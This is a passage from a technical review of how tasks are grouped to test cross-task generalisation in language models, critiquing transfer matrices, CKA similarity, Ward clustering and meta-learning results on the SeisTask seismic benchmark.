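The last three partitions control for this by fixing the test tasks and using 45 training tasks each time. Their multi-task gains differ by at most 0.23 points, so training on classification tasks prepared models for classification no better than training on other formats did. Ye and colleagues conclude that their categories may not match how models learn transferable skills, and call their design "flawed". But classification is a very broad category, so narrower ones, such as NLI, may still matter.

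### Grouping tasks by the wording of their definitions

Text embeddings can replace sorting tasks by hand. A language model turns each task's written definition into a vector, and a clustering algorithm such as k-means groups the vectors by their nearest centre.

Isonuma, Mori and Sakata (2023), in *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization*, compared such groups with random splits. Their method learns the instructions used in training. It divides the training tasks into two sets, trains a model on the first, and adjusts the instructions to improve the model's performance on the second. The comparison was meant to show whether the second set should contain varied tasks or similar ones. With varied tasks, the instructions are adjusted on a wider range, but some of the tasks may closely resemble those in the first set.

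Isonuma and colleagues made 16 random splits and 16 splits based on k-means clustering of task definitions, then chose the best of each kind on validation data. The final test used the same 119 tasks for both. On ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's word sequence the output reproduces, the model with the random split scored 36.1 and the model with the k-means split scored 35.0. They describe the difference as not significant.

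This comparison tests which split is more useful during training. It doesn't show whether a k-means group is harder to transfer to, because neither the groups nor the random sets were used for the final test. Choosing the best of 16 also reveals little about a typical split of either kind.

When Isonuma and colleagues plotted embeddings of the task definitions, tasks of the same type lay close together, so grouping tasks by the wording of their definitions probably reproduces much of the human sorting. It may also have the same weaknesses as the human sorting, since definitions of SQuAD and QNLI could read very differently. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) argues that semantic similarity ignores how a model behaves on the tasks, and instead uses a statistical affinity between 309 fine-tuning tasks.

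### Fine-tuning on one task and then another

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, measured transfer directly. They took 33 tasks, divided equally between classification (including one task that predicts a number), question answering, and sequence labelling, in which the model labels every word, for example as a noun or verb. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on a source task and then on a target task. If BERT scores $p_t$ on target $t$ without the source and $p_{s \to t}$ with it, the relative gain is

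$$g_{s \to t} = \frac{p_{s \to t} - p_t}{p_t}.$$

The table shows the gain from the best source in each class, averaged over the targets, when both source and target have at most 1,000 training examples. The limit removes the advantage of large source datasets.

| Class of the source | Classification targets | Question-answering targets | Sequence-labelling targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 23.7% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
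| Question answering | 37.3% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
| Sequence labelling | 29.3% | 30.0% | 10.2% |

Question answering and sequence labelling gained most from sources in their own class. Classification gained least from its own, so holding out all other classification tasks would have left its best sources in training. But when the sources kept all their data, classification tasks were the best sources for classification, with an average gain of 56.9%, against 45.6% for sequence labelling and 44.3% for question answering. The human-defined classes therefore predicted transfer well in this data regime but badly in the other. Relative gains exaggerate improvements on targets with low starting scores, so a few such targets could have shifted these averages.

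Vu and colleagues then tried to predict the best source task without testing every source-target pair. Their text embedding averages BERT's representations of a dataset's inputs and ignores the labels. Their task embedding measures which parts of a fine-tuned BERT matter for the task. They compute the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to each weight, square it, and average the squares over the training examples. Squaring prevents gradients of opposite sign from cancelling. If a weight's gradients on two examples are 2 and −2, their mean is 0 even though the weight affects both predictions, but their mean square is 4. They apply the same calculation to BERT's activations and compare two tasks by the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors.

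They ranked all 32 possible sources for each target by similarity and recorded the rank of the source that was actually best. A random ranking would give an average rank of 16.5. When the source and target each had at most 1,000 examples, the average rank with the task embedding was 5.5 for sequence labelling, 7.5 for question answering and 11.6 for classification. With the text embedding, it was 10.1, 7.6 and 13.2, respectively. For classification targets with only the ten other classification tasks as candidates, the task embedding's average was 4.2, not much better than the 5.5 expected by chance.

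The text embedding linked tasks whose text came from the same source, while the task embedding also linked two part-of-speech tasks with text from different sources. Neither embedding predicted that part-of-speech tagging would help greatly with DROP, a question-answering dataset. Vu and colleagues used the embeddings to choose training tasks, not to build a held-out cluster, so their results support using the embeddings to measure distances between tasks but don't test a split based on those distances.

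Zhou, Xu and McAuley (2022), in *Efficiently Tuned Parameters are Task Embeddings*, represented each task by the few parameters updated during parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and reported that this predicted transfer between tasks better than earlier methods did on 22 tasks. Weight changes did much worse in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026), which applied the approach of Taskonomy to 15 player roles in nine text games. The similarity of two models' weight changes identified the game and the role but barely predicted transfer. In several cases, training on game A helped with game B while training on B harmed performance on A, which a symmetric similarity measure cannot represent.

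### Nine fine-tuned models on ten tests

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine copies of Llama 3.2 3B, an open-weight language model, each on 10,000 examples from one dataset. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested every copy on up to 2,000 examples from each of ten test sets without further adaptation, and used a larger Llama model to judge whether the answers matched the correct ones. The resulting nine-by-ten matrix of scores can be used to check a human-defined task category directly.

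The table shows percentage accuracy on six of the tests. MetaMath is used only for training, and GSM8K is the corresponding test of mathematical word problems. Goat consists of arithmetic problems, often with large numbers, and Magicoder consists of programming problems. Flipkart, Amazon and IMDB are collections of reviews that the model has to classify by sentiment.

| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K | Goat | Magicoder | Flipkart | Amazon | IMDB |
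|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.78 | 6.36 | 21.55 | 63.55 | 31.80 | 51.45 |
| MetaMath | 44.96 | 5.40 | 20.50 | 46.10 | 21.60 | 49.65 |
| Goat | 13.42 | 24.65 | 21.65 | 57.85 | 25.45 | 53.00 |
| Magicoder | 19.18 | 8.45 | 29.38 | 70.90 | 28.10 | 51.15 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 8.57 | 7.75 | 20.75 | 12.10 | 21.85 | 46.80 |
| MNLI (inference) | 9.33 | 6.00 | 20.55 | 5.85 | 37.70 | 53.50 |
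| Pile (toxicity) | 12.66 | 8.16 | 21.47 | 83.90 | 32.80 | 51.00 |
| Flipkart | 14.59 | 5.96 | 21.84 | 92.65 | 38.70 | 77.15 |
| Amazon | 12.97 | 9.15 | 22.48 | 39.95 | 61.25 | 69.05 |
| IMDB | 12.78 | 6.96 | 22.19 | 85.55 | 31.40 | 91.45 |

The three sentiment datasets could be held out as a cluster. Models trained and tested on the same sentiment dataset average 81.8% accuracy. The average falls to 57.0% for models trained on a different sentiment dataset and to 41.6% for models trained on non-sentiment datasets, so the human category does track transfer on average. But moving to another dataset within the category lowers accuracy by 24.8 points, and leaving the category lowers it by only 15.4 more. In the invented four-task matrix earlier, by contrast, most of the loss came from crossing between clusters.

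The advantage of staying within the category is also uneven. On IMDB it is clear, since both of the other sentiment models beat every outside model. On Flipkart, however, the toxicity model reached 83.90% and the Amazon model only 39.95%. The outside average on Flipkart is low only because the paraphrase and inference models scored far below random guessing among three labels. They may have carried over patterns learned from their own labels. Without those two, the outside models average 64.7% on Flipkart, compared with 62.8% for the other sentiment models.

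Training on programming raised the GSM8K score by 9.40 points, compared with 3.64 for the arithmetic dataset Goat, while training on MetaMath lowered the programming score by 1.05 points. Krishna and colleagues suggest that output length explains part of these results, because programming answers are closer in length to GSM8K solutions than Goat's short answers are. The three datasets also differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that explanation.

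Their evidence on label balance is more direct. They raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from about 20% to 50% and retrained. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.15% to 57.80%. The task's name and definition stayed the same, so grouping tasks by either one would have missed the change. They also report a rise from 39.10% to 50.05% on the toxicity test, but their main matrix gives the starting figure as 49.10%, which would make the rise less than one percentage point. One of the two starting figures is presumably a misprint.

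### Whether human categories match other transfer matrices

The strongest statistical check of human task categories uses readouts of a model's activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained a readout on each of 25 reasoning tasks and applied it to the other 24, for a total of 600 transfers. The 92 transfers between tasks of the same reasoning type worked better on average than the other 508. Transfers that share a task aren't independent, so the difference was tested by shuffling the type labels among tasks rather than among individual transfers. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference in either of the two language models. This is good evidence that the types capture some similarity between tasks, although readouts may not transfer in the same way as fine-tuned models.

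Categories can also capture one similarity between tasks and miss another. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measured how an unwanted behaviour spread after narrow fine-tuning, across 12 combinations of three subjects, such as medicine, and four kinds of task. The behaviour spread most strongly between combinations with the same kind of task, so a split by subject would have left tasks closely related to the test tasks in the training set.

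Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, also transfers unevenly between tasks. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained each model on 1,000 questions from one of six reasoning domains. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the models did poorly on the games. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), which includes separate training runs on 95 tasks, fully mastered tasks transferred no better than partly learned ones.

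Transfer between tasks can depend as much on the reward as on the training questions. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved performance on mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with checkable answers. Clusters based on one training method's transfer matrix may therefore be wrong for another method.

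### Tasks the model may have met in pretraining

All these models were trained on large amounts of text before fine-tuning, so a task held out of fine-tuning may still appear in that text. The model behind FLAN was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues note that this text may have contained some of the test examples, but a later analysis found no evidence that the overlap substantially affected their results.

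Pretraining can teach the skill a held-out task tests, even if the pretraining data contains no test examples. Web text includes summaries, reviews with star ratings, and questions followed by answers. In FLAN, for example, about 10% of the pretraining data was not in English, so the model had already been trained on other languages when Wei and colleagues held out translation. FLAN also translated into English better than out of it, as expected from mostly English pretraining text.

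Fine-tuning on other tasks can also help less, or even hurt, when the test task resembles pretraining. FLAN beat its own untuned model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of which amount to completing a sentence. Ye and colleagues saw losses on a task that splits web addresses into words, which is close to BART's pretraining task of repairing damaged text. They suspect that training on other tasks made the model forget part of what it had learned. In such cases, distance from the fine-tuning tasks would predict difficulty poorly, because much of the relevant training happened during pretraining.

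Comparing the fine-tuned model with the untuned one, as in the first row of the table from Krishna and colleagues, shows how much fine-tuning added, but it doesn't make the task new to the model. Suppose a model scores 84% on a held-out cluster after fine-tuning on other clusters, and 85% when the fine-tuning includes related tasks. The clusters may be close together, or the model may have learned the skill so well in pretraining that neither kind of fine-tuning could improve its score much. If the untuned model already scores 83%, the second explanation is more likely. Repeating both runs from a model whose pretraining text lacked the skill would distinguish the two explanations, but that requires control over the pretraining data and a way to recognise the skill in it.

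## How 243 seismic tasks were measured and split

Language datasets differ in many ways at once, and a pretrained model may already have been trained on a held-out task. Myren and colleagues avoided both problems by simulating their tasks and training small networks from scratch. Each of the 243 tasks in their benchmark, SeisTask, is to classify five-second ground recordings as containing either a seismic event, such as an earthquake, or only noise. Because the tasks share these two labels, a network trained on one can classify recordings from any other without a new output layer.

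### Five simulator settings with three levels each

The simulator sends a pulse through a two-dimensional slice of ground, about 3 km on each side, and computes the motion at a receiver. Myren and colleagues varied five settings at three levels each and used every combination, which gives $3^5 = 243$ tasks.

| Setting | What it controls | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | Number of small round bodies in the ground | 0, 2 or 4 |
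| Layers | Number of horizontal layer partitions | 0, 2 or 4 |
| Velocity | Speed of the compression waves (km/s) | 1.5–3.75, 3.75–6 or 1.5–6 |
| Frequency | Frequency of the source pulse (Hz) | 1–8, 8–15 or 1–15 |
| Source | Shape of the source pulse | Ricker, Spike or Gabor |

They ran the simulator 210 times for each combination, with random positions for the source and receiver and random ground within the chosen settings. They added real noise with five times the signal's power to every signal, using recordings from INSTANCE, a public Italian collection. Each signal starts at a random moment, so a network can't learn to look at a fixed time. Each task also includes 210 recordings of pure noise, for a total of 420 recordings.

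The noise has the same distribution in every task, so only the signals shift. This changes $p(x)$, because signals make up half of the inputs. It also changes $p(y \mid x)$, because a faint wiggle is more likely to be an event in a task whose events look like that wiggle. But two tasks can't have opposite labels, since an event counts as an event in every task.

Some of the 243 tasks are probably near-duplicates. With the Spike source, changing the frequency only makes the pulse start earlier or later, and the random starting times should remove that difference. The 81 Spike tasks would then form 27 sets of three near-duplicates. The circles may also have little effect, because they are 20 to 100 m across and the compression waves are 100 m to 6 km long, so most waves would pass them almost undisturbed. Near-duplicates would be useful as a control, because they show what scores to expect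 from two tasks with hardly any shift.

### The share of other networks that a task's own network beats

Myren and colleagues trained ten networks on each task, or 2,430 in all, using 50 recordings of each class. Running every network on every task gave the cross-task accuracy matrix, with each entry $a_{uv}$ averaged over the ten networks from $u$. They then computed, for each task $u$,

$$p_u = \frac{1}{242} \sum_{v \neq u} \mathbb{1}\{a_{uu} > a_{vu}\},$$

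where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This is the share of the other 242 tasks whose networks do worse on $u$ than $u$'s own networks do. The main text of the paper words it the other way round, as the share that do better, but its reading of the results fits the equation. All the accuracies in the comparison come from the same test task, so $p_u$ doesn't depend on whether that task is easy or hard.

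Without any shift, the networks trained on $u$ would have no advantage on $u$, so their rank among the 243 candidates would be equally likely to fall anywhere from first to last. The 243 values of $p_u$ would then spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds even if some networks are better than others on every task. In the extreme case, where the ranking is the same on all tasks, each possible value of $p_u$ occurs exactly once.

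The argument holds only if no network has trained on the test recordings. Suppose there is no shift and every network scores 80% on new recordings. If the test for a task used all 420 of its recordings, including the 100 that its own network had trained on, and that network got 98 of those 100 right, its accuracy would be 84.3%. It would beat nearly all the other networks, and $p_u$ would be close to 1 for every task. Myren and colleagues set recordings aside for evaluation in their later experiments, but they don't state which recordings they used for the accuracy matrix.

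Even with held-out recordings, a $p_u$ of 1 shows that a shift exists but not how large it is. In the invented four-task matrix at the start, $p_u$ is 1 for all four tasks, although A and B transfer to each other with a loss of only about 5 points. It would still be 1 if every transfer fell to chance.

Averaging more networks can also raise $p_u$ without any change in the tasks. Suppose a task's own networks are on average 1 point more accurate than the others, and the accuracy of a single network has a standard deviation of 2 points. The average $p_u$ would then be about 0.64 with one network per task, 0.87 with ten, and almost 1 with a hundred.

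The measured values of $p_u$ were concentrated near 1, with some spread below it. Myren and colleagues conclude that networks learn both something specific to their own task and something that transfers to other tasks. The concentration near 1 supports task-specific learning, provided that the test recordings were held out from training. The lower values support transfer less directly. If networks trained on another task do as well as a task's own networks, they must have learned something useful for that task, unless it is so hard that even its own networks do no better than chance.

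The accuracies themselves would show how much transfers. Guessing between two balanced classes gives 50%, so transfer can be measured as the share of the accuracy above 50% that remains when the task changes. If the four-task matrix described such tasks, networks trained on D would keep 33 of the 38 points on C, and networks trained on A would keep 20. The histogram of $p_u$ can't distinguish these two cases.

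### CKA on the pooled recordings of two tasks

Myren and colleagues calculated a distance for every pair of tasks by comparing the networks' representations. For tasks $u$ and $v$, they fed all 840 recordings from both tasks to the networks from $u$ and to those from $v$. Each network passes a recording through convolutional layers, which respond to short patterns, and then averages each response over time. The representation of a recording is the resulting set of 192 averages, taken just before the final classifier.

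The score $s_{uv}$ is linear CKA multiplied by 100, averaged over all 100 ways of pairing a network from $u$ with a network from $v$. For a task paired with itself, the average is over the 45 pairs of different networks. The whole table takes almost 3 million CKA computations, but no further training.

CKA doesn't use the labels, but it should depend on which signals the networks recognise. Suppose, in a simplified case, that each network represents a recording by a single number, 1 if it detects an event and 0 if it doesn't, and never mistakes noise for an event. Linear CKA then equals the squared correlation between the two networks' outputs. A quarter of the pooled recordings are signals from $u$, a quarter are from $v$, and half are noise.

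| What the two networks detect | Accuracy on each other's task (%) | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Each only its own task's signals | 50 and 50 | 0.11 |
| Each its own signals and half of the other's | 75 and 75 | 0.22 |
| One detects both, the other only its own | 100 and 50 | 0.33 |
| Both detect both | 100 and 100 | 1.00 |

CKA rises with cross-task accuracy, as the method requires, but not in proportion. The middle two rows have the same average accuracy but different CKA scores, so CKA distinguishes partial success in both directions from success in only one. Real networks produce 192 numbers instead of one, and some of the variation in those numbers may not affect the classification, which would weaken the link between CKA and accuracy.

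The inputs also affect the score. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), notes that CKA scores change significantly when the inputs come from a different data distribution. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that similar inputs tend to have similar representations in the first few layers, even in untrained networks, so two networks can look alike because of structure in the data. In SeisTask, the inputs change with every pair of tasks. If the signals of two tasks stand out clearly from the noise, that pair could get a higher score than another pair whose networks are just as different. The pooling step comes after all the convolutional layers, which should limit the effect. Running untrained networks on the same 840 recordings would show how much of it remains.

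### Whether similarity follows accuracy

Myren and colleagues checked the CKA scores against the accuracy matrix. They averaged the two transfer directions, $(a_{uv} + a_{vu})/2$, to get the cross-task accuracy of each pair, then binned the pairs by similarity and plotted the accuracy of each bin. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with similarity, and they conclude that similarity is a reliable, quantitative measure of model-relevant shift.

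The plot shows a trend but not how well similarity predicts the accuracy of a single pair. There are $243 \times 242 / 2 = 29{,}403$ pairs, and averaging within bins removes most of their scatter. Suppose the correlation across single pairs is only 0.2, so similarity explains 4% of the variation in accuracy. With 20 equal bins of about 1,470 independent pairs each, the correlation between the bin averages would be about 0.99. The plot also rescales accuracy to unit variance, so it doesn't show how many points accuracy changes for a given rise in similarity. A scatter plot of all pairs, with its correlation and its slope in accuracy points, would show both.

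Task difficulty could produce a similar trend. Networks trained on easy tasks may learn much the same patterns every time, whereas networks trained on hard tasks may partly fit noise and so differ from one another. Take an easy pair with own-task accuracies of 90%, a cross-task accuracy of 88% and a similarity of 80, and a hard pair with 70%, 68% and 50. Similarity and cross-task accuracy are both higher for the easy pair, but moving between tasks costs 2 points in both pairs. The check should therefore use the transfer loss,

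$$\frac{a_{uu} + a_{vv}}{2} - \frac{a_{uv} + a_{vu}}{2},$$

which subtracts cross-task accuracy from own-task accuracy. All four entries are already in the matrix. If similarity still predicts this loss, the trend does not come from difficulty alone.

The pairs are also far from independent, because every task belongs to 242 of them. A task with unusually good networks would raise the accuracy of all its pairs. Counting the pairs as independent would be an error that Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call inflating the units of analysis. In their example, a researcher measures ten people twice and counts 20 independent points, which lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.63 to 0.44. The inflation would be much larger in SeisTask, where the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level would be about 0.13 with 243 independent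 points but about 0.011 with 29,403.

The Mantel test, originally developed for epidemiology, deals with this by shuffling tasks instead of pairs. *Identification of genes associated with complex traits* describes the test as comparing two matrices, then repeatedly shuffling the rows and columns of one and comparing again. For SeisTask, one matrix would hold the similarities and the other the transfer losses. Each shuffle would reassign the 243 task names in one matrix, so a task's 242 entries would move together. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as high as the original one.

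But free shuffling assumes that any task could take the place of any other. SeisTask's structure breaks this assumption, because tasks that share four of the five settings are likely to resemble each other in both matrices. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) studied the same problem in spatial data, where nearby places resemble each other. When this resemblance was strong, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate between 25% and 40%.

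One remedy would be to shuffle only the levels within each setting, for example by swapping the names Ricker and Gabor throughout one matrix. There are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ ways to do this, and all of them preserve the number of settings that any two tasks share. The test would then show whether the matrices are more similar than that number alone would explain. But with this many networks the correlation is almost certainly above zero, and for building a split, its size matters more than its p-value.

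### From similarities to a tree

The distance between two different tasks is $100 - s_{uv}$. Two networks trained on the same task don't score exactly 100, so Myren and colleagues set each task's distance to itself to zero. The shortfall would be a useful baseline. If two tasks have an average similarity of 85, both between networks from the same task and between networks from different tasks, CKA doesn't distinguish them, yet their distance is 15. Subtracting $s_{uv}$ from the average of $s_{uu}$ and $s_{vv}$, instead of from 100, would correct for this. The correction matters most if networks are much less consistent on some tasks than on others.

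They then clustered the tasks with Ward's linkage, which depends on how much each merger increases the squared spread within groups. Randriamihamison, Vialaneix and Neuvial (2019), in *Applicability and Interpretability of Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering With or Without Contiguity Constraints*, give the increase for groups $G$ and $H$ as

$$\delta(G, H) = \frac{|G|\,|H|}{|G| + |H|}\, \|\bar{x}_G - \bar{x}_H\|^2,$$

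where $|G|$ is the number of items in $G$ and $\bar{x}_G$ is their centre. The fraction is 1/2 for two single tasks and 50 for two groups of 100, so large groups join high in the tree even if their centres are fairly close.

A tall final join is therefore weak evidence for two separate groups. Suppose 243 tasks lie evenly along a line of length 1. If the last join merges the two halves, their centres are 0.5 apart and $\delta$ is about 15.2. The join before it merges two quarters whose centres are 0.25 apart, so $\delta$ is about 1.9. The last join is eight times as high, or nearly three times if the software plots the square root of $\delta$, even though no gap separates the halves.

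### When $100 - s$ behaves like a distance

Ward's formula needs centres, and therefore needs the tasks to be points in a Euclidean space. CKA provides such points if all networks receive the same inputs. Centre the two networks' matrices of inner products between inputs, called Gram matrices, and divide each by its Frobenius norm to get $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$. Both then have length 1, and their inner product is CKA, so

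$$\|\tilde{K} - \tilde{L}\|_F^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\langle \tilde{K}, \tilde{L} \rangle = 2\,(1 - \mathrm{CKA}).$$

So $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ is half a *squared* Euclidean distance. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study the same construction without dividing by the norms, and also feed both networks the same inputs.

Because $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ is a squared distance, it can violate the triangle inequality. If three Gram matrices lie at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ is 0.29 between neighbours but 1.00 between the first and last, which is more than the two smaller values combined. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes that CKA doesn't yield a metric as usually defined but that its arccosine does. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) describes that arccosine as the length of an arc on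 the sphere of normalised Gram matrices.

Ward's method works with squared distances, so $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ is the right quantity if the software treats its input as already squared, but programs differ on this. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that two widely used functions gave different results for the same table, and warned that using unsquared distances where squared ones are required can produce a very different tree. The *linkage* function in SciPy, a common Python library, squares its input, so giving it $100 - s$ would square the distances a second time.

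A small example shows how this can change a split. Suppose four tasks have the distances AB = 5, AC = 6, CD = 16, BC = 20, AD = 35 and BD = 56. A and B merge first. If the numbers are already squared, the distance from {A, B} to C is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 6 + 2 \cdot 20 - 5}{3} = 15.7.$$

This is less than CD, so C joins A and B, and the final two groups are {A, B, C} and {D}. If the software squares the numbers first, the same distance is

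$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 6^2 + 2 \cdot 20^2 - 5^2}{3}} = 16.8.$$

Now C is closer to D, and the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}. Squaring gives extra weight to large distances. Myren and colleagues don't name their software, so it isn't clear which version they used.

Choosing the right input would solve the problem only if every network were given the same recordings. In SeisTask, the recordings change with each pair, so a task has a different Gram matrix for every partner and no fixed point in any space. Among the simplified event detectors, network A detects the signals of tasks A and B, network C detects those of B and C, and network B detects all three. Networks A and B agree perfectly on the pooled recordings of A and B, as do networks B and C on the pooled recordings of B and C. But on the recordings of A and C, networks A and C each detect only their own task's signals. The distances are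 therefore 0 from A to B, 0 from B to C, and 89 from A to C, and no three points can have these values as distances or squared distances.

Giving every network the same set of recordings would make the distances geometrically consistent again. If all three networks in this example received recordings from A, B and C, the distances would be 50, 50 and 94, which fit half-squared distances between real points. For SeisTask, one could take ten recordings from each of the 243 tasks and feed all 2,430 to every network. But the similarity of two tasks would then depend mostly on recordings from other tasks.

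Sources disagree about how much it matters when distances aren't Euclidean. SciPy's documentation calls the result of Ward's method incorrect in that case, and *ClustGeo* (2017) calls the usual variance criterion meaningless. Randriamihamison and colleagues are more lenient, noting that the procedure still runs and that its linkage still measures how mixed a group is, although it no longer describes spread around a centre. The lenient view seems reasonable for a benchmark, because the split only has to separate tasks that networks treat differently. But the split should not depend on the choice of clustering method. This could be checked with average linkage, which uses the distances directly and needs no centres. If it kept most of the same tasks together, the non-Euclidean distances would be a minor concern.

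### The first cut

The tree's first branching divides the 243 tasks into groups of 102 and 141. Myren and colleagues used the 102 for testing and the 141 for training and validation. In their basic set-up, they chose 29 of the 141 at random for validation, so the validation tasks resemble the training tasks rather than the test tasks.

Each combination of levels for three of the settings contains nine tasks, so a rule that used only three settings would hold out a multiple of nine. The test group has 102 tasks, which is not a multiple of nine, so the split must depend on at least four settings, or chance must have decided where some tasks went. Counting the tasks at each level of each setting on both sides of the split would help to tell which. The near-duplicates would also help, because if the split often separates Spike tasks that differ only in frequency, chance played a considerable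 part.

Myren and colleagues identified two subgroups within the 141 tasks, Train A and Train B. Train B is much more similar to the test tasks than Train A is, so the three groups may lie along a gradient with Train B in the middle. A gradient would still be good enough for an out-of-distribution split, which needs a large distance between training and test tasks but doesn't require empty space between them. The size of the shift would then depend on where the cut is made and how often training samples from each subgroup.

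As a last check, they compared average accuracy between groups. Accuracy dropped markedly when networks trained on Train A or Train B were tested on the 102 test tasks. This comparison again changes the test data, so harder test tasks could explain part of the drop. The accuracy matrix would also allow comparing these networks with networks trained on other test tasks, using the same recordings.

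### The same networks on both sides of the check

The same 2,430 networks provide both the similarities that define the groups and the accuracies used to confirm them. If the networks from one task trained badly, they might have low similarity and low accuracy with every other task. Clustering could then put that task in the wrong branch, and its low accuracy would appear to justify the placement.

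Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show how serious such reuse can be in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They simulated 100 points with no groups, divided them into three clusters, and tested whether the clusters had different averages. The standard test found differences far too often. Splitting the points in half didn't help, because they had to use the second half's values to assign its points to clusters before testing them.

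The SeisTask check is less circular than that, because Myren and colleagues grouped the tasks by CKA and compared the groups on accuracy. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that using data twice doesn't always invalidate a result, and cites a definition under which the harm depends on whether the selection and the test are related when there is no real effect. If chance variation in CKA were unrelated to chance variation in accuracy, grouping by CKA would not bias the accuracies. They are probably related here, but the bias should be small. Each accuracy is an average over ten networks, and the comparison between training and test groups averages 14,382 pairs of training and test tasks, so a few networks that did badly by chance could hardly cause a marked drop.

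As in the four-task example, a fairer check would be to train new networks on different recordings and compare the existing groups using only the new networks' accuracies. Each task would stay in the group found with the old networks, so the difficulty with split data in Gao and colleagues' example wouldn't arise. A version that needs less computation would cluster the tasks using five of the existing networks per task and measure accuracy with the other five, on recordings that neither set was trained on.

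All these networks also have the same architecture, the largest of four, with 274,017 trainable parameters. The later experiments use the same split for the other three architectures, the smallest of which has 389 parameters. A network that small may learn patterns so crude that they work equally well on both sides of the split, or barely work on either. Myren and colleagues also chose 50 training recordings per class for this analysis because that number showed the relationships between tasks most clearly, but some of their later networks train on far fewer. Recomputing the accuracy matrix with the smallest network would show whether the same 102 tasks are also shifted for that network.

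## How models adapted to the held-out seismic tasks, and whether task diversity helped

Myren and colleagues built the group of 102 test tasks to find out when meta-learning handles a shift better than ordinary training does. They trained networks on the other 141 tasks using two meta-learning methods, Reptile and FOMAML, and using ordinary training, which pools all the recordings without regard to task. They then fine-tuned every network separately on each test task, using $K$ recordings per class, with $K$ set to 1, 5, 10 or 50. As a baseline, they trained networks from scratch on each test task alone.

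The experiments used networks of four sizes, with 389, 3,921, 24,593 and 274,017 parameters, and six amounts of training data, set by a number $N$ between 5 and 50. Networks trained on the 141 tasks used $2N$ recordings per class from each task, and networks trained from scratch used $3N$ per class from their single task.

A second test set, OOD-STEAD, has 35 tasks made of real recordings from the Stanford Earthquake Dataset. Each task combines 300 earthquakes from a narrow range of signal-to-noise ratios with 300 recordings of noise. The noise comes from a different collection than SeisTask's, so both the earthquake and noise classes shift.

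### Where meta-learning won, tied and lost

| Comparison | SeisTask test tasks | OOD-STEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning and ordinary training, small network or little data | Meta-learning usually level or ahead | Meta-learning level or ahead |
| Meta-learning and ordinary training, large network and much data | Level, or ordinary training ahead | About level |
| Meta-learning and training from scratch, $N \le 10$ and $K \ge 5$ | Meta-learning usually ahead | Meta-learning ahead |
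| Meta-learning and training from scratch, large $N$ | Meta-learning usually ahead | Training from scratch ahead |

Models trained with meta-learning also adapted faster. In the first five rounds of fine-tuning, Reptile and FOMAML usually matched or beat ordinary training. With the second-largest network and one recording per class, ordinary training eventually reached a higher accuracy on SeisTask, but the model then overfitted and its accuracy fell.

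The table is based on each method's best accuracy on the evaluation data over up to 20 rounds. Someone with one labelled recording per class couldn't tell which round was best, because they would have no data left for validation. The table therefore doesn't show the accuracy lost to overfitting, and it probably understates meta-learning's practical advantage.

Reptile did as well as FOMAML or better in most cases, but neither clearly won. With five or more recordings per class, however, Reptile takes five gradient steps per round and FOMAML takes one, so after 20 rounds Reptile has taken 100 steps and FOMAML 20.

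The baseline trained from scratch used far more data from the test task than the other networks did. At $N = 10$, it trained on 30 recordings per class and still performed worse on OOD-STEAD than meta-learned networks that had adapted on five. At $N = 50$, it trained on 150, compared with at most 50 for the others, and outperformed them. Myren and colleagues suggest that networks trained on more data become "dug-in" and need more examples to learn a very different distribution. That may be true, but raising $N$ also gives the baseline more data, which could explain the result by itself. A fairer baseline would train from scratch on the same $K$ recordings.

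The data for this baseline on OOD-STEAD are also unclear. The paper reserves 250 of the 300 recordings per class for evaluation, which leaves 50 for training, not the stated 150. The networks trained from scratch must have been trained on less data than stated, evaluated on a smaller set, or evaluated on some of their training data.

### Moderately similar but slow to learn

OOD-STEAD looked moderately similar to SeisTask by CKA. But the networks reached their best accuracy almost at once on the SeisTask test tasks, while on OOD-STEAD they quickly reached good accuracy and then improved slowly for many more rounds. Myren and colleagues conclude that the effective shift is larger than the similarity score suggests.

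Slow improvement alone is weak evidence for this. For example, accuracy on one task might rise from 66% to 70% in the first round and stay there, while accuracy on another rises from 80% to 85% in the first round and reaches 88% in the fifteenth. The network is more accurate on the second task throughout, but it takes 15 times as long to reach its maximum there, perhaps because it has more left to learn.

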